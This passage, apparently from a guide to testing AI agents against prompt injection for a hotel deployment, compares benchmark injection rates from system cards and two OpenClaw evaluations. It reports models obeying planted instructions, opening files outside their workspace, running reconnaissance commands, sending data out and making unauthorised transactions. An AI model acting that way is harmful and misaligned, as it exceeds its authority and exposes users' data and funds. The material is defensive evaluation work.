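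The hotel should give this tester its code, rules and logs, so that the result doesn't depend on keeping the design secret. The tester can be a person, or another model that proposes attacks and receives a score for how far each one got. The hotel sets a limit in advance, for example 500 attempts over two days, and records how many attempts the tester needed for the first success. After fixing the weakness, the hotel keeps the successful attack as a regression test. Passing that test isn't evidence about new attacks, because the hotel changed the program to stop this one.

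A skilled tester may push the guest assistant's attempt rate very high, but if the separation works, no private tool should execute. Even one execution would mean that the software has a defect or that somebody missed a route, and the engineer should add that route to the scripted suite. The same expectation doesn't apply to the operations assistant, which is allowed to use `send_email` and `refund_payment`. The tester should therefore spend most of their effort on planted instructions for that assistant and on harmful combinations of the guests' three tools.

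Fixed collections also become too easy. OpenAI has retired two of its older prompt-injection tests because recent models nearly always pass them. According to the Japanese news digest TechFeed, Anthropic replaced an earlier benchmark for the same reason.

### Injection rates of current models

The newer benchmark Anthropic uses comes from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attacks. TechFeed reports that Anthropic and Gray Swan developed it with the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both government bodies. It contains 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios involving coding, tools and graphical interfaces.

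Developers publish such results in system cards, the documents that describe how they tested a model. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the figures from the card for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI used a larger Gray Swan collection of 1,810 attacks for GPT-6 Astra. Both cards estimate the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds:

| Model | Anthropic's card (July 2026) | OpenAI's card (September 2026) |
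|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | Not tested |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% | Not tested |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not tested | 8.5% |

Sol's two figures show how much a rate depends on the attacks and the set-up, so you can't tell from the table how Astra compares with Opus 5. The Astra figure also reflects OpenAI's safeguards as well as the model itself.

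The number of attempts also matters. A single attempt succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.2% of cases. If every attempt had the same independent chance, at least one of 15 would succeed about 3.0% of the time. The figure in the card is 2.0%, probably because the successes cluster in a few easier scenarios. The hotel should look for the same pattern, because one kind of ticket could succeed often even if the average is low.

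Astra did much better against OpenAI's own automated attacks, resisting 99.79% of them, compared with 96.23% for Sol. These rates are per query, not per 15 attempts. OpenAI also trained Astra with an automated attacker from the same programme, so Gray Swan's collection is probably better evidence of how Astra handles unfamiliar attacks.

VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that in Anthropic's tests of browser agents, 31.5% of hijacking attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 without safeguards and 0.5% with them. The first figure describes the model in that test, and the difference shows the effect of the safeguards in the software around it. A hotel that ran Opus 4.8 in its own program shouldn't assume it would get the lower rate.

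The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If the scenarios are treated as independent runs, the upper bound on the attack success rate is 2.3%. This is a very good result, but it applies only to Anthropic's own software and the attacks in that test.

The type of task can matter more than the safeguards. For Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reports no successes in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. In a graphical interface without safeguards, 17.8% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. With safeguards, 57.1% still succeeded by the 200th. An injection rate therefore means little unless the developer also states the type of task, the number of attempts and the safeguards.

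OpenAI also tested whether a written policy on when to ask for approval reduced harmful outcomes. It ran models with and without the policy in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complex permissions. The policy lowered unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4% for Sol and from 6.8% to 4.3% for Astra. Astra's rate of leaking data hardly changed (4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it). These figures measure how well each model follows its instructions. A dispatcher that required a verified approval for every payment would not depend on the model to ask for one.

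### Two evaluations of OpenClaw

In *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand* (March 2026), Shan, Xin and colleagues tested OpenClaw with six models and 47 attack scenarios. The scenarios included disguised commands, planted instructions and attempts to open files outside the agent's workspace. Each scenario ran for up to three turns, and the test program logged every tool call.

The researchers then added a layer that looks for risky calls and either blocks them or holds them for approval. These are the shares of scenarios that ended without the attack succeeding:

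| Model | OpenClaw alone | With the approval layer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.0% | 91.5% |
| Qwen3 Max | 68.1% | 72.3% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 48.9% | 65.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27.7% | 31.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.4% | 25.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 17.0% | 19.1% |

Every row of the first column used the same software, so the differences there come from the models. OpenClaw enforced little in that part of the test. If a shell command tried to reach a file outside the workspace, the test program logged it but didn't block it. Shan and colleagues report that only 17% of "sandbox escape" attacks failed on average. This shows mainly that the models were willing to open such files, and is little evidence of how well a container would have stopped them.

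The second column shows the results with an added software layer, which blocked between one and eight more scenarios for each model. Kimi, Gemini and DeepSeek carried out a planted instruction even with the layer on. The layer checks each call separately, so it can also miss an attack that the model splits into several harmless-looking steps. Shan and colleagues left tests with real human approvers for later work. Their score counts only blocked attacks and does not measure whether the models completed their tasks.

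Wang and colleagues published the second evaluation in April 2026. They ran 205 attack cases on OpenClaw and five commercial products based on it:

| Product | Successful attacks | Share of 205 |
|---|---|---|
| QClaw (Tencent) | 113 | 55.1% |
| AutoClaw (Zhipu AI) | 102 | 49.8% |
| KimiClaw (Moonshot AI), with Kimi K2.5 | 84 | 41.0% |
| ArkClaw (Volcano Engine) | 61 | 29.8% |
| OpenClaw, with Kimi K2.5 | 50 | 24.4% |
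| OpenClaw, with GPT-5.4 mini | 40 | 19.5% |
| MaxClaw (MiniMax) | 33 | 16.1% |

Each row measures a model and its software together. QClaw's 113 successes, for example, reflect Claude Sonnet 4 as well as Tencent's software. Two comparisons separate the model's effect from the software's. Replacing GPT-5.4 mini with Kimi K2.5 in OpenClaw added 10 successes. Running Kimi K2.5 in KimiClaw instead of OpenClaw added 34, which Wang and colleagues attribute to KimiClaw's more permissive tools and longer chains of actions.

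KimiClaw's web page also blocks messages that contain certain sensitive terms before they reach the model. The model then makes no attempt, but that doesn't mean it would have refused. A test that records only the final outcome can't distinguish a blocked message from a refusal by the model.

Many of the successes were ordinary diagnostic commands, such as listing a computer's network connections. Cases of this kind, which Wang and colleagues call reconnaissance and discovery, account for 38 of QClaw's 113 successes. A programmer might reasonably want an agent to run these commands on her own computer, but on the hotel's server, any of them would be a failure if a guest had caused it, because guests shouldn't reach a shell at all. QClaw also carried out more serious attacks, including 12 of the 15 that tried to send data out.

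The two studies also report different results for the one combination they share, Kimi K2.5 in OpenClaw. Attacks succeeded in 34 of Shan and colleagues' 47 scenarios (72%) but in only 50 of Wang and colleagues' 205 cases (24%). The versions and settings may have differed, but the choice of attacks probably explains much of the gap. Neither percentage reliably predicts the success rate in another installation. The hotel should therefore rerun its own attacks whenever it changes the model or updates the software, and it should change only one of them at a time.
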